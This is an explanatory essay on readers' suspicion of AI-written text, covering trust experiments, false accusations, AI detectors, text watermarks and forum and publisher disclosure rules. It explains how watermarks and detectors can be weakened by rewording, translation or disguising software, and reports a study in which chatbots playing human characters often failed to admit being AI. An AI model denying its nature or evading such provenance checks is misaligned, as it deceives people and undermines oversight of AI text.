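The habit now has an abbreviation, "AI;DR" ("AI; didn't read"), adapted from "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Furze (2026), in *AI;DR*, traces it to a joke on the social network Mastodon in September 2024. It caught on in February 2026, after someone used it to dismiss a long resignation letter by a safety researcher at Anthropic. Two days later, a blog post titled "AI;DR" reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The blogger asked why anyone should read what nobody had bothered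 to write. Furze thinks it is sensible for each reader to dismiss text this way, because there is too much bad AI text to read it all. But together, these readers end up dismissing real writers over their punctuation and word choice.

### The Replicant Effect

Researchers studied this kind of suspicion before ChatGPT existed. In three experiments reported in *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) asked Americans to rate the trustworthiness of Airbnb hosts from their profiles. The hosts had written all the profiles themselves, so any loss of trust came only from participants' beliefs about who wrote them.

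In the first experiment, half the participants thought AI had generated every profile, and the other half thought the hosts had written them. Average trust was 66.64 out of 100 in both groups. In the second, participants heard that AI had written some of the profiles but not which ones. The more they suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted its host. That result alone doesn't show that suspicion causes distrust, since people may be more likely to suspect that a host they already dislike used AI.

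The third experiment was designed to settle this. Jakesch and colleagues first found 15 profiles that people tended to think looked AI-written and 15 that looked human. They then showed a mixture to 208 new participants, in four groups that had heard different things. These averages follow from the published regression:

| What participants heard | Trust in hosts with human-looking profiles | Trust in hosts with AI-looking profiles |
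| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosts wrote them all | 69.3 | 71.1 |
| AI wrote some (no labels) | 71.5 | 70.3 |
| AI wrote some (AI-looking ones labelled) | 71.3 | 68.7 |
| AI wrote some (participants guessed which before rating) | 69.4 | 66.2 |

Participants who thought hosts had written all the profiles slightly preferred the ones that looked AI-written. When participants believed the set mixed human and AI writing, they preferred the profiles that looked human-written. Jakesch and colleagues called this the *Replicant Effect*, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

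In the lemon model, every unknown writer loses equally if readers can't tell texts apart at all. In this experiment, hosts whose profiles looked human lost no trust, but hosts whose style matched a popular idea of AI writing did, even though they had written their profiles themselves. Without labels or guessing, their average trust rating was less than a point below the level in the first group, although they went from 1.8 points ahead of the human-looking profiles to 1.3 points behind.

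Later studies only partly support these findings. Joos and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Navajas Fernández and colleagues in which AI-altered video reduced trust most when people saw it alongside unaltered video, which is broadly consistent with the Replicant Effect. *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024) reports that when readers knew which short synopses were AI-written, they gave those lower scores, while scores for the human ones hardly changed. When readers wrongly believed that AI had written all the synopses, they rated both the human and AI ones as less readable. This conflicts with the first Airbnb experiment, where believing that everything came from AI did not lower trust. Perhaps people expect less of AI in creative writing than in a host's description of a room.

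Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, studied how suspicion of AI use affects people looking for work. In three experiments, participants read press releases by fictional freelancers and said whether they suspected AI. When they did, they rated the writing lower and were less willing to hire the freelancer. The experiments found some evidence that participants suspected men more than women, and people with East Asian names more than people with names like Brett Larsen. Participants did not judge suspected work more harshly in one group than in another. As in the second Airbnb experiment, participants formed their own suspicions, so poor writing may have caused some of the suspicion as well as the low ratings.

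### Readers who suspect nothing

Zhu and Molnar, and Joos and colleagues, found, though, that people reading everyday messages or LinkedIn posts tend to assume a person wrote them. Readers of political messages may be warier. In the experiment in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 39% of participants who saw no label thought a person had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. The survey question itself may have prompted some of them to consider AI.

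This is consistent with the lemon model, which assumes that readers know how much AI text they face. Readers who don't know keep reading, so human writers keep their whole audience until readers find out. Even before then, hidden AI writing harms readers, who lose 0.6 points on the average essay in the worked example with *h* at 0.3.

Readers' suspicion of hidden AI use probably varies a great deal with the kind of writing and who wrote it. A post by an unknown developer on a programming forum arouses far more suspicion than a thank-you note from a friend. As stories about exposed AI use spread, readers could become suspicious of more kinds of writing.

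### Accused of using AI

The best-documented false accusation involves a student essay, not a published text. Orion Newby was a first-year student in a support programme for autistic students at Adelphi University in New York State. Turnitin, which makes software for checking student work, rated his world history essay as 100% AI-generated, while two other detectors rated it as human-written. Newby denied using AI, but the university found him guilty of misconduct, and he sued. In January 2026, a New York judge annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear his record, calling its decision "without valid basis and devoid of reason" (GradPilot, *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker*, 2026).

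Courts usually leave academic standards to universities, but the standard wasn't in dispute here. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) reports that both sides agreed that generating the essay would have been cheating and disagreed only about whether Newby had done it. The judge was reviewing the university's decision, so the ruling establishes that Adelphi had no good grounds for its finding. It doesn't quite prove who wrote the essay, though few people accused of using AI will get a clearer result.

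An agent or publisher can drop a writer over suspected AI use without proving anything. Jerry Falade's first crime novel reportedly drew an offer of more than two million dollars. *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that his agents withdrew the book in 2026 after people who had read it said it looked like AI. Falade denies using AI, and nobody has publicly established whether he did. If he is telling the truth, other people's hidden use of AI has cost him a great deal, because readers would hardly have suspected him in 2019.

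Westenberg, who is autistic, argues in *The AI writing witchhunt is idiotic* that suspicion falls hardest on neurodivergent people and those writing in a second language, whose phrasing can resemble what detectors and readers associate with AI. Readers may not make allowances for second-language writers, since only 23% of people in the developer-blog survey said they would respond differently if a non-native speaker had used AI to help with the language.

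Writers have also begun to change how they write. A memoirist in Fortune (2026) describes using a prompt that strips AI-sounding features, such as tidy metaphors, even from sentences written by hand. The memoirist had come to find the style too unpleasant to use, including in sentences that were otherwise good. The memoirist had openly disclosed AI help with a book and wasn't trying to avoid an accusation of using AI.

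### Declaring that a person wrote it

Human writers can label their own work if AI users won't label theirs. A *human-written label* is a statement or certificate that a person wrote a text without AI-generated wording. A dealer's guarantee can serve the same purpose in Akerlof's market, because the dealer has to pay for any lemons sold under it.

dynomight has turned the rule of typing every word by hand into a public guarantee, with exceptions for quotations and clearly labelled AI output. It is backed by the risk of later embarrassment. Today's detectors may miss some AI text, but future ones will probably be better at recognising the output of today's models, and the old posts will still be online for them to check. A liar would therefore be betting against every detector that anyone builds in the years to come.

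How much a writer risks on that bet depends on their reputation. dynomight writes under a pseudonym, but the blog is older than AI blog posts and has a reputation to lose. Someone who makes the same promise from a new account risks almost nothing, because they can abandon the account and open another. The guarantee is therefore most convincing when it comes from established writers, even though they need it least.

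The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, offers a "Human Authored" certification which, according to the Fortune memoirist, runs on the honour system. Such a certificate could add something to a personal promise if authors feared losing it, or if lying to a professional body felt worse than lying to strangers. Otherwise, dishonest authors can get one as easily as honest ones.

Several companies sell software that produces stronger evidence. *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a WIRED report, lists programs such as Workings, Blindproof and Human Ink, which record and timestamp an author's typing or revisions. Pangram's Max Spero objects that someone can type out AI text by hand or have software imitate the typing. Honest authors may also have incomplete records, because they move between documents or dictate notes into a phone. *Early Drafts and Process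 Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (Friedman, 2026) describes an author whose agent dropped her after a publisher became suspicious, even though she had shown 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans. Friedman argues that drafts can't rule out AI use, because a writer can use AI at every stage of revision.

Labels that nobody checks can make the problem worse. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, the law professor Salomé Viljoen warns of "humanwashing", in which companies gain credit for supporting human creators but don't enforce their own labelling rules. She also describes a fight over who controls bylines, which already work as informal human-written labels. The newspaper chain McClatchy introduced a tool that turns reporters' work into new articles, and the company wanted to publish these under the reporters' names. One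 executive said human bylines would show "authority" to Google and so improve the articles' search rankings. Journalists at several of its papers responded by withholding their bylines. If readers learn that a byline no longer means the reporter wrote the story, they have less reason to trust it on stories the reporter did write.

Even a true label may not raise readers' opinion of a text much. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 people a very short story labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written, or with no author line. Participants thought the human-labelled stories had taken far longer to write, typically around two and a half hours. Yet the labels had no reliable effect on how much they enjoyed the story or how creative they found it. In the experiment on political messages, those labelled as human-written were not significantly more persuasive than those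 labelled as AI-written. Readers who already assume a person wrote the text learn little from being told so. The label should matter more where suspicion is common, but neither experiment tested that.

The main objection to human-written labels is that they stigmatise harmless uses of AI. Suppose, with the same values as before, that people write 20 of 100 essays without AI and another 20 using AI only to check their spelling, and that AI generates the other 60. The first 40 are each worth 10 to a reader. Without labels, an essay is worth 5.2 on average, which is enough to make it worth reading. If the 20 writers who used no AI certify their work, people wrote only a quarter of the remaining 80 essays. Those essays are worth 4 on average, so readers stop reading them. Readers are better off overall because they can go straight to the certified essays, but the writers who only checked their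 spelling lose their audience, even though their essays are just as good.

dynomight wants to avoid this, and opposes pressing writers to declare themselves AI-free. Many people who use AI harmlessly are already afraid to say so. Pressing AI users to disclose is no better in dynomight's view, since it amounts to a tax on honesty. The proposal is that writers who have chosen limits should state them, wherever they fall. Someone who uses AI to check spelling could say exactly that and avoid being grouped with people who generate whole essays.

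A statement of how AI was used is fairer than a single certificate, but it requires more of readers, who have to read it, believe it and care about the difference. As long as even "AI only proofread this" lowers readers' trust, a writer who checks spelling with AI has good reason to say nothing.

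## Can anyone check who or what wrote a text?

Writers can lie about having written every word themselves, so readers may want evidence that doesn't depend on the author. They can run the text through an AI detector or look for a watermark added by the model's developer. In a live conversation, they can also ask the model what it is, but this is rarely possible with a published text.

### How detectors score a text

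Developers build a detector by training a neural network on a large number of texts that they know were written by either people or language models. The network scores a new text by how closely its wording resembles the AI examples, and the detector flags the text as AI-written if the score is above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff catches more AI text but also flags more human writing. A company can therefore advertise almost any detection rate if it doesn't also report how often its detector flags human writing.

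Pangram scores a document in segments, so it can label a text as "mixed". Its developer puts the false positive rate on news at about 0.001%, or one article in 100,000. Outside tests have found higher but still very low rates. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared Pangram with two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, and an older open-source detector. Pangram did best and the open-source detector did worst. Russell and colleagues cite a false positive rate of 0.08% from that study, close to the 0.10% they found on opinion pieces from before ChatGPT.

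The researchers also ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had classed as human-written, and GPTZero agreed on 98.4% of them. If Pangram was right about all 500, GPTZero wrongly flagged eight, a false positive rate of 1.6%. But Pangram may have missed some AI articles that GPTZero caught, and comparing the two detectors can't show which was right.

### Short, translated and second-language texts

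Short texts contain less evidence for a detector to use. Jabarian and Imas nevertheless found that Pangram's error rates stayed near zero on passages of 50 words or fewer, and on AI text that "humanizer" programs had reworded to disguise it. Visokay and colleagues were more cautious about length and excluded very short pages from their web estimate.

Translation can hide AI writing from a detector. Russell and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, translate 300 English articles into 12 languages, then ran the detector Pangram on the translations. Pangram had labelled a third of the originals AI-generated, a third mixed and a third human-written. The AI scores fell by 13% on average after translation. Pangram's verdict on whether a text involved any AI use was the same for the translation and the English original in 83.2% of cases overall, but in only 74.7% for Vietnamese. Most of the mismatches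 were AI articles that now passed as human. Most of the human-written articles still passed as human, even though GPT-4.1 had written the translations.

The worst results for human writers come from an older study of people writing in a second language. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged more than half of the essays as AI, but they made very few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The researchers blamed the detectors' reliance on word predictability, since people with a smaller vocabulary tend to choose more predictable words. When ChatGPT rewrote the essays with richer vocabulary, the detectors flagged far fewer of them as AI.

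Those detectors date from 2023, so the result is weak evidence of how well Pangram now handles text by second-language writers. But it shows that a detector can work well for most people and still be useless for one group.

None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026. Developers train a detector on text from the models available at the time, so its detection rate is the figure most likely to go out of date. A new model doesn't change existing human texts, so its release shouldn't raise the false positive rate on them. Retraining the detector to catch the new model could, so each version of the detector needs its own test.

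### How many flags are right?

When a detector flags an article as AI-written, the chance that the flag is right depends on the detector's error rates and on how common AI text is.

If 9% of 10,000 articles are AI texts, roughly the share in the newspaper audit, and the detector catches 95% of them, it correctly flags 855 of 900. With a false positive rate of 0.08%, it also flags about 7 of the 9,100 human-written articles, so about 99% of the articles it flags are AI texts. With a false positive rate of 1%, it flags 91 human-written articles, and that share falls to about 90%.

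In general, if a share *a* of texts are AI and the false positive rate is *f*, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{0.95a}{0.95a + f(1 - a)}$$

The same detector can be reliable on one site and poor on another:

| Share of texts that are AI | Flags that are right, *f* = 0.08% | Flags that are right, *f* = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 35% | 99.8% | 98% |
| 9% | 99% | 90% |
| 1% | 92% | 49% |

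On a site where almost nobody uses AI, half the people flagged by a detector with a 1% false positive rate did not use it. A successful ban on AI text would therefore make each remaining flag more likely to be wrong.

Prolific writers are also more likely to get a false flag. If each of 100 human-written posts carries an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one false flag is 63%. With a 0.08% risk per post, it is about 8%. But the risks aren't independent, because a person's style carries over from post to post, so a few writers will probably be falsely flagged repeatedly and most never will. For those few, a second flag from the same detector adds little evidence. A different detector is a better check, as in Orion Newby's case, where two others contradicted Turnitin.

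Detectors analyze wording, so an editor can't learn from even a correct flag who or what came up with the argument. A detector is likely to flag a text if someone worked out the argument over several weeks and had a model write it up, and likely to miss a model's argument that someone put in their own words.

A flag also doesn't show whether anyone checked the facts. Russell and colleagues found false claims in many AI-generated articles, which is a good reason to check a flagged one, but they found none in most of the articles. Cable adds that if someone reads an AI-generated article aloud on camera, an audience may trust it more than a human-written article with an em dash in it, but neither cue is a good way to judge whether an article is true.

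### Hiding a signal in word choices

A watermark gives more direct evidence than a detector because the model's developer adds the signal deliberately. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and…". The next word could well be "overcast" or "grey", and the model normally uses a random number to choose. With a watermark, the software computes that number from a secret key and the few preceding words. The word choices still look random to readers, but anyone with the key can check whether they fit it.

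Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's method, which belongs to a family of techniques that began with a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson's version is the easiest to follow. For every word *i* that could come next, the software uses the key and the preceding words to compute a number *r* between 0 and 1. If the model gives the word a probability of *p*, the software picks the word with the highest value of

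$$r_i^{1/p_i}$$

Over many contexts, each word still comes up at the rate set by the model's probabilities. The signal is that the chosen words tend to have high values of *r*.

Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of one half. The software picks the word with the higher *r*, which averages two-thirds because it is the higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1. If a person who doesn't know the key chooses the word, its *r* averages one half. The difference is too small to detect from one word but becomes clear over many. After 16 such choices, a typical watermarked passage is about 2.3 standard deviations above the average expected by chance, which is roughly the threshold for a 1% false positive rate. After 100 choices, it is almost 6 above.

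Real text must be much longer than 16 or 100 words for a watermark to be detected, because most words aren't free choices. Anthropic gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica*. After "Principia", the model is almost certain to write "Mathematica" whatever the value of *r*, so the word carries almost no signal. Watermarks are therefore weaker in factual passages, mathematics and code.

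### Why editing weakens it

Changing a word also damages the signal in the words after it, because each number depends on the words before it. Suppose the software uses the previous four words, and an editor changes a quarter of all words, chosen at random. A word keeps its signal only if it and the four before it are all unchanged, which has a probability of 0.75⁵, or about 24%. With only about a quarter of the signal left, the passage would have to be about 18 times as long to give the same confidence. Changing the same number of words in one block would do far less harm, because the rest of the passage would keep almost all its signal.

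Detection of OpenAI's text watermark, textGrain, also drops steeply when words are changed, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). The watermark is easiest to find in longer passages on subjects that leave some freedom of wording. In unedited text about psychology, the detector found it in about 80% of passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95% of passages twice as long. It did substantially worse on mathematics.

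The company measured those detection rates at a target false positive rate of 1%, so the earlier arithmetic applies here. If AI wrote 900 of 10,000 short passages and all 900 carried the watermark, about 89% of the detector's hits would be right. If only 300 carried it, because other companies' models wrote the other 600, that share would fall to 71%. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, which described the French company's own method in December 2026, gives detection rates of 91% to 95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At that false positive rate, about 97% of hits would be right with 300 marked passages.

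Writers could also fear forged watermarks. A European Commission study (2026) lists resistance to forgery among the things a good marking technique needs, along with surviving edits and being easy for outsiders to check. Someone who learned to imitate a company's mark could make another person's writing test positive. Having the company's model reword that writing might be enough to do the same.

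### Which companies mark text, and who can check

Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that Google built SynthID-Text into its Gemini chatbots in 2024, and that its researchers believed this was the first large-scale use of a text watermark. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would mark Claude's text, and OpenAI announced its plans for marking ChatGPT's text in October. Both companies cite the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to make AI output identifiable by machines.

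| Company | Text that carries a watermark | Who can test text for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Gemini's app and website, and text from its developer interface | No public tool |
| Anthropic | Current Claude models and several older ones, worldwide | Eligible organisations, such as regulators, media and researchers, and some businesses |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, in a rollout announced in October 2026; business customers elsewhere can opt in | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

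Google's customers have had trouble finding out whether its models' text carries a watermark. The developer of a small European game asked on the company's forum, in a thread titled *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* Someone who appears to work for Google replied that the text had no watermark and that Google had no plans to add one, but later said that the text was watermarked. Another reply confirmed that outsiders can't test text from Google's hosted models. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a public checker that takes only images, video and audio.

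Anthropic says it watermarks text everywhere because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. According to Cable, the company marks more than the EU's voluntary code requires, including some kinds of text that the code exempts. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says Anthropic plans to widen access to its detector, which is still in private preview. OpenAI is keeping its detector off the public web, citing "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives" (quoted in Rijo).

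An ordinary reader who suspects a blog post therefore can't run any of these tests. Watermarks may still affect writers, because the signal stays in the text. Someone who publishes lightly edited Claude text today risks exposure if readers later get access to Anthropic's detector, much as a writer who lies about using AI risks being caught by a future version of Pangram. Carefully rewriting the text would greatly reduce that risk.

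### What a watermark proves

Text with Claude's watermark was probably processed by Claude at some point. Anthropic says it can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. The watermark contains nothing that could identify the user or their conversation.

The result of a watermark test depends on how many words the model chose, which can be very different from how much it contributed. When a model transcribes handwritten notes exactly, as ChatGPT did for Cable, it chooses none of the words, so the text would carry no watermark. A handful of suggested sentences would probably be too little to detect. But if Cable had written the article in German and Claude had translated it, the whole text would carry a watermark, because Claude would have chosen every English word.

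This could be bad for people who write in their first language and publish in English. The two methods may disagree about their articles. In the translation test, Pangram still classified most human-written articles as human after a model had translated them, while a watermark would mark the same translations as AI. Neither result is a mistake, because the watermark shows that a model chose the words, while Pangram seems to respond to something that translation preserves, perhaps the article's structure or the order in which it presents information.

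A missing watermark proves even less. The text may be too short to carry a detectable one, or a person may have reworded it. It may also come from an older model, or from one that the user runs on their own computer without a watermark. Each company's key works only for its own models, so a reader trying to rule out AI would have to run every company's test and would still miss text from models that don't add a watermark. A writer therefore can't use a clean result to prove that a text is human-written.

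### What the model itself will admit

Chatbot developers' honesty rules mostly cover what a model tells the person using it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which was published in January 2026 and is used in training, applies its honesty rules to Claude's sincere assertions. Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. A persuasive essay that a user requested doesn't count as a lie, even if Claude disagrees with it.

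OpenAI draws a similar line in its Model Spec, which it describes in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) as a public window into how it shapes its models' behaviour. The 2025 versions apply the honesty rule to what the assistant states in its own voice and use the rules on harm to decide whether it should help a user mislead someone else.

On either approach, a model doesn't lie to anyone by drafting a column for someone else to sign. Within limits, this is reasonable, because the model usually can't determine whether the user will publish the draft, rewrite it or add a label. Even if every draft ended with a disclosure, the user could delete it. Whoever publishes the text remains responsible for telling readers.

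People talking to a chatbot have better protection, though it is inconsistent. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disclosure by Design* that an AI system should always say what it is when someone asks. They distinguish a system's identity from its role, so a chatbot playing a maths tutor or a girlfriend can stay in character when asked about the part, but if someone asks whether it is human, it should say clearly, without evasion, that it is an AI.

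The team, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, then tested how often current models do this, using 7,000 text conversations and 42,000 voice ones. Models playing an ordinary assistant often disclosed at high rates. The rates dropped substantially when the model played a human character, and instructions from whoever set up the chatbot could suppress disclosure almost entirely. Results also varied a lot between companies, and between text and voice.

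Gausen and colleagues prefer that the model itself disclose that it is an AI, rather than an on-screen notice, because a business that builds a chatbot into its own service can leave the notice out. They also think watermarks and similar tools place a large burden on users, who must know that a tool exists, get access to it and understand the result. They propose, among other remedies, training models to disclose that they are AI and adding filters that detect questions about identity.

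These tests concern chatbots in conversation, such as an automated account that a reader is arguing with on social media and can ask whether it is human. A reader can't question a published essay this way. Pasting it into a chatbot and asking "Did you write this?" doesn't help either, because a chatbot normally has no record of what it wrote for other people and will often guess.

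## How have forums, newsrooms and publishers required disclosure?

No test can show how much of the thinking behind a text was its author's. Sites and publishers that want readers to know about AI use must therefore ask authors, estimate it from the wording, or do both. Their rules differ in who must disclose AI use, what they must disclose, who sees the disclosure, and what happens to people who ignore the rule. Two online forums have explained their choices in unusual detail, and both changed their rules within about a year.

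### LessWrong: from effort to marked blocks

LessWrong's moderators published *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* in March 2025, after more posts and comments began to look partly or wholly AI-written. Established users could include AI wording in a post if they added significant value to it, vouched for all of it, and spent at least one minute per 50 words (half an hour for a 1,500-word essay). They had to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoid the stock style of an AI assistant. First-time writers couldn't use AI text at all.

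An author who met these conditions didn't have to tell readers about AI wording in the body of a post. Labels were for raw AI output, which users could put in a collapsible section as long as the post made sense without it.

Moderators can't see how long someone spent on a draft, so style was the easiest condition to check. But one commenter pointed out that a writer could almost meet it by telling the model not to write in the standard style. Another, apparently a moderator, said that AI submissions had become much harder to recognise in the previous month or two, and expected that the team would soon be unable to recognise them.

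The moderators later admitted that the style condition had amounted to a ban on AI text. They had enforced it fairly consistently against new users but very inconsistently against established ones. In March 2026, they replaced the guideline with the marked blocks announced in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*.

The new rule depends on who worded the text, not how much effort went into it. Text belongs in a block if a model wrote it, even if a person later edited it, or if a model substantially revised a person's draft. The rule exempts light editing, computer code, and facts or arguments that authors found with AI's help but put in their own words. A moderator said the limit of light editing falls somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row or adding paragraphs. An automated detector screens text outside the blocks and rejects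 posts that score above a threshold. It now screens established users' posts too, and the moderators said they would lower the threshold.

The moderators based their reasoning partly on TsviBT's essay on testimony, but they didn't rely on its claim that AI text has no thinking behind it. For them, it was enough that the author hadn't written the words. If a reader asks why an author is so confident, the author may have to admit that the model wrote the sentence and that they aren't actually confident. The moderators distrusted AI editing for the same reason. A model adds qualifiers and swaps words in ways that change the meaning, and its smooth style makes the changes easy to overlook.

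One moderator partly disagreed, worrying less about false first-person statements than about the implied promise that every sentence in a post is interesting and worth adding to the discussion. This moderator wanted the blocks to look like quotations so that people skimming a post wouldn't mistake AI text for the author's. Oliver Habryka preferred a subtle design. The team wanted readers to be able to find out where a passage came from without being constantly reminded of it, and feared that authors would avoid using a conspicuous block.

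The design was too subtle for many readers. AI text appeared in a slightly different font, with the model's name at the start and a small symbol at the end. Several people thought that only the first sentence or paragraph of the announcement's demonstration block came from AI. One nearly wrote to complain that the announcement broke its own rule. Another followed the site through a feed reader, which stripped out the marking.

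Other members objected to what the rule covers. One thought it unworkable because people who discuss their ideas with a model pick up its vocabulary and can't realistically mark every borrowed term. A moderator replied that the rule applies only to whole phrases. Another member suggested marking the human passages instead, arguing that AI help will soon be normal and that a voluntary label feels less like a punishment. One member compared the restrictions to xenophobia and wanted a separate section of the site for AI-assisted posts.

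A more serious objection is that the rule doesn't cover AI research. One member cared more about whether a model had supplied the facts than whether it had supplied the words. Another, unsure what to think of research done with AI, pointed to a post on solar storms. Its author had used AI for research, and the moderators had chosen to promote it. A user later showed the post to an expert and reported that most of its plasma physics was wrong. A moderator who had defended the post tentatively accepted that it had more errors than he would have wanted, but still thought critics were wrong to focus on the AI research. Under the 2026 rule, a post like this needs no block if a person worded it, even if many of its mistakes came from a model.

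The announcement contains no figures on how often the detector rejects human writing, so it is hard to say how much harm the stricter screening does. Established users now risk having their own writing rejected, as new users did before.

### The EA Forum: from self-disclosure to automatic labels

The EA Forum is the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Its moderators published the *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (2026) on 7 May and replaced it with a second version on 3 July. The first version required authors to put a note at the top of a post if AI had written substantial parts of it.

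The moderators saw this as a compromise between banning AI text and letting readers' votes deal with it. They decided against a ban because some writers find AI very helpful and some readers don't mind the result. They thought votes would not be enough because so many AI posts look worth reading. A reader may spend time on such a post before realizing that it contains a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas and a lot of padding.

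The self-disclosure rule lasted eight weeks. Some people who had used AI only for research, or not at all, added unnecessary notes, which put warnings on harmless posts. Others posted low-effort AI text that began by claiming that they had substantially edited it and endorsed it, so some of the worst posts opened with something close to a recommendation.

During those weeks, the moderators had been running posts through Pangram to decide whether they needed a note, and found it "remarkably accurate". Under the second version, the site scans every new post with Pangram and gives it one of four results: no label, "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". Authors no longer have to disclose anything, although they can still explain how they used AI. The site doesn't label comments or short posts ("quick takes"), but asks people to mention AI use in them.

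The moderators chose broad bands over exact scores so that the labels wouldn't depend on Pangram being completely accurate. They also set the boundaries so that some posts containing a little AI text would get no label. Authors can save a draft and see a few seconds later which label it would receive. If they disagree, they can email the moderators or report their own post.

The case for the change depends mostly on the moderators' impressions. They didn't count unnecessary or misleading notes, or explain how they had established that Pangram was accurate. The problem they describe is still believable, given how much trust writers can lose by disclosing.

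Automatic labels stop authors from choosing flattering wording, but unlike a good note, they don't show what the author contributed. The preview may also help people avoid a label. Some may rewrite a draft by hand until the label disappears, which at least makes them think about the sentences, but others could run it through a program that disguises AI text.

Most of the members' objections were to the first version. One member said that a note at the top spoils the opening of an essay, and that the site's default warning box was scaring people into declaring even copy-editing. A moderator replied that readers who learn about the AI halfway through have already wasted their attention. Another member thought the note's position implied something shameful, which might push people towards ways of working that needed no note, even if their posts got worse. The moderator agreed that one purpose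 had been to slightly discourage drafting with AI, but expected few posts to get worse as a result.

Members also disagreed about whether wording should matter so much. One pointed out that someone who accepted a model's faulty research and wrote it up by hand would need no label, while someone who worked through many drafts with a model would need one. A defender of labels replied that votes would deal with bad research but couldn't show him whose words he was reading. He wanted to know because he came to the forum to talk to people.

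The same defender compared labels to the ingredient list on packaged food. Another member answered that readers, who can't see what is in their food, can see every word of a post and judge it for themselves. This answer works for an argument whose steps are all on the page, but not for a first-hand report that readers have to take on trust.

Both forums now depend on a detector, but a mistake has different consequences on each. If LessWrong's detector flags a human-written post, the site rejects it. On the EA Forum, the post appears with the wrong label, and the author can dispute the label while people read the post. The EA Forum's approach is gentler on writers whose style resembles AI text, though a false public label could still damage their reputation.

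### Books that only Amazon knows about

Amazon's self-publishing arm, Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), has asked authors about AI use since 2023 but doesn't publish their answers. KDP's *Content Guidelines* require authors to tell the company about AI-generated text, images or translations when they publish a book or republish an edited one. Authors don't have to disclose AI-assisted content.

Amazon's definitions depend on whether the author or a tool wrote the first version. If a tool wrote it, the text counts as AI-generated even after substantial human editing. If the author wrote it and then used a tool to "edit, refine, error-check, or otherwise improve" it, the text is only AI-assisted. Amazon sets no limit on how much the tool may change, so authors apparently don't have to declare that a model reworked every sentence of their draft, but do have to declare a model's draft that they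 mostly rewrote by hand. LessWrong would require the text to go in a block in both cases.

Amazon does not seem to have tightened this rule in 2026, although many people believe it did. Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing tools, compared 94 archived copies of the rule's page with the current one in *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026), and found the same wording since 20 September 2023. Amazon did reduce the number of books an author can publish. *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (Rogelberg, 2026) still gave the limit as three titles a day in September 2026, but by late November it was two a week in each format. The old limit allowed more than a thousand books a year, while the new one allows about a hundred in each format. The new limit may do more against mass-produced books than the disclosure rule, since it works even when authors lie about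 using AI.

Amazon doesn't show book buyers what authors declare. Publishers Weekly's *Amazon Issues New AI Guidelines for Its KDP Platform* reported that, when the rule began, Amazon didn't intend to identify AI-written books publicly, although a source said this could change. In 2026, ScribeCount, which provides software for self-published authors, was still telling them that their answer goes only into Amazon's internal records and doesn't affect royalties or search ranking.

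This prevents outsiders from measuring compliance. None of the self-published novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues sampled carried a public disclosure, and Rogelberg reports that Pangram classed more than 90% of the text as AI in nearly 1,000 of them. Buyers would have seen the same product pages whether all of the novelists had told Amazon the truth or none had.

Amazon says it uses software and human reviewers to enforce its guidelines, and it can reject or remove a book, subject to appeal. Its spokesperson told Rogelberg that it removes books that break the guidelines "whether AI-generated or not". The declaration may help Amazon manage its catalogue, but it does not correct the false impression that a human name on the cover can give.

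A traditional publisher can withdraw a book. In March 2026, Hachette cancelled the US release of the horror novel *Shy Girl* and withdrew it from sale in Britain after people alleged that its author, Mia Ballard, had used AI to write it. Ballard denied using AI for the novel.

### Newsletters that readers can scan

On 21 July 2026, the newsletter platform Substack added a button that lets readers run a text through Pangram to estimate how much of it a person wrote. The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight ‘Claudefishing’* reports that the button works on posts, notes, replies and comments of more than 100 words published on or after that date. Only the person who asks for the scan sees the result.

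Substack writers don't have to disclose anything, but they can add a statement called "How I make this". They write it once in their settings, and it appears whenever somebody scans their work for AI, according to the newsletter post *Substack's AI Detector Isn't Broken*. Writers can also turn detection off before or after they publish a post. Another newsletter writer turned it off, and explains in *This is the Line* that readers who try to scan those articles see a notice instead.

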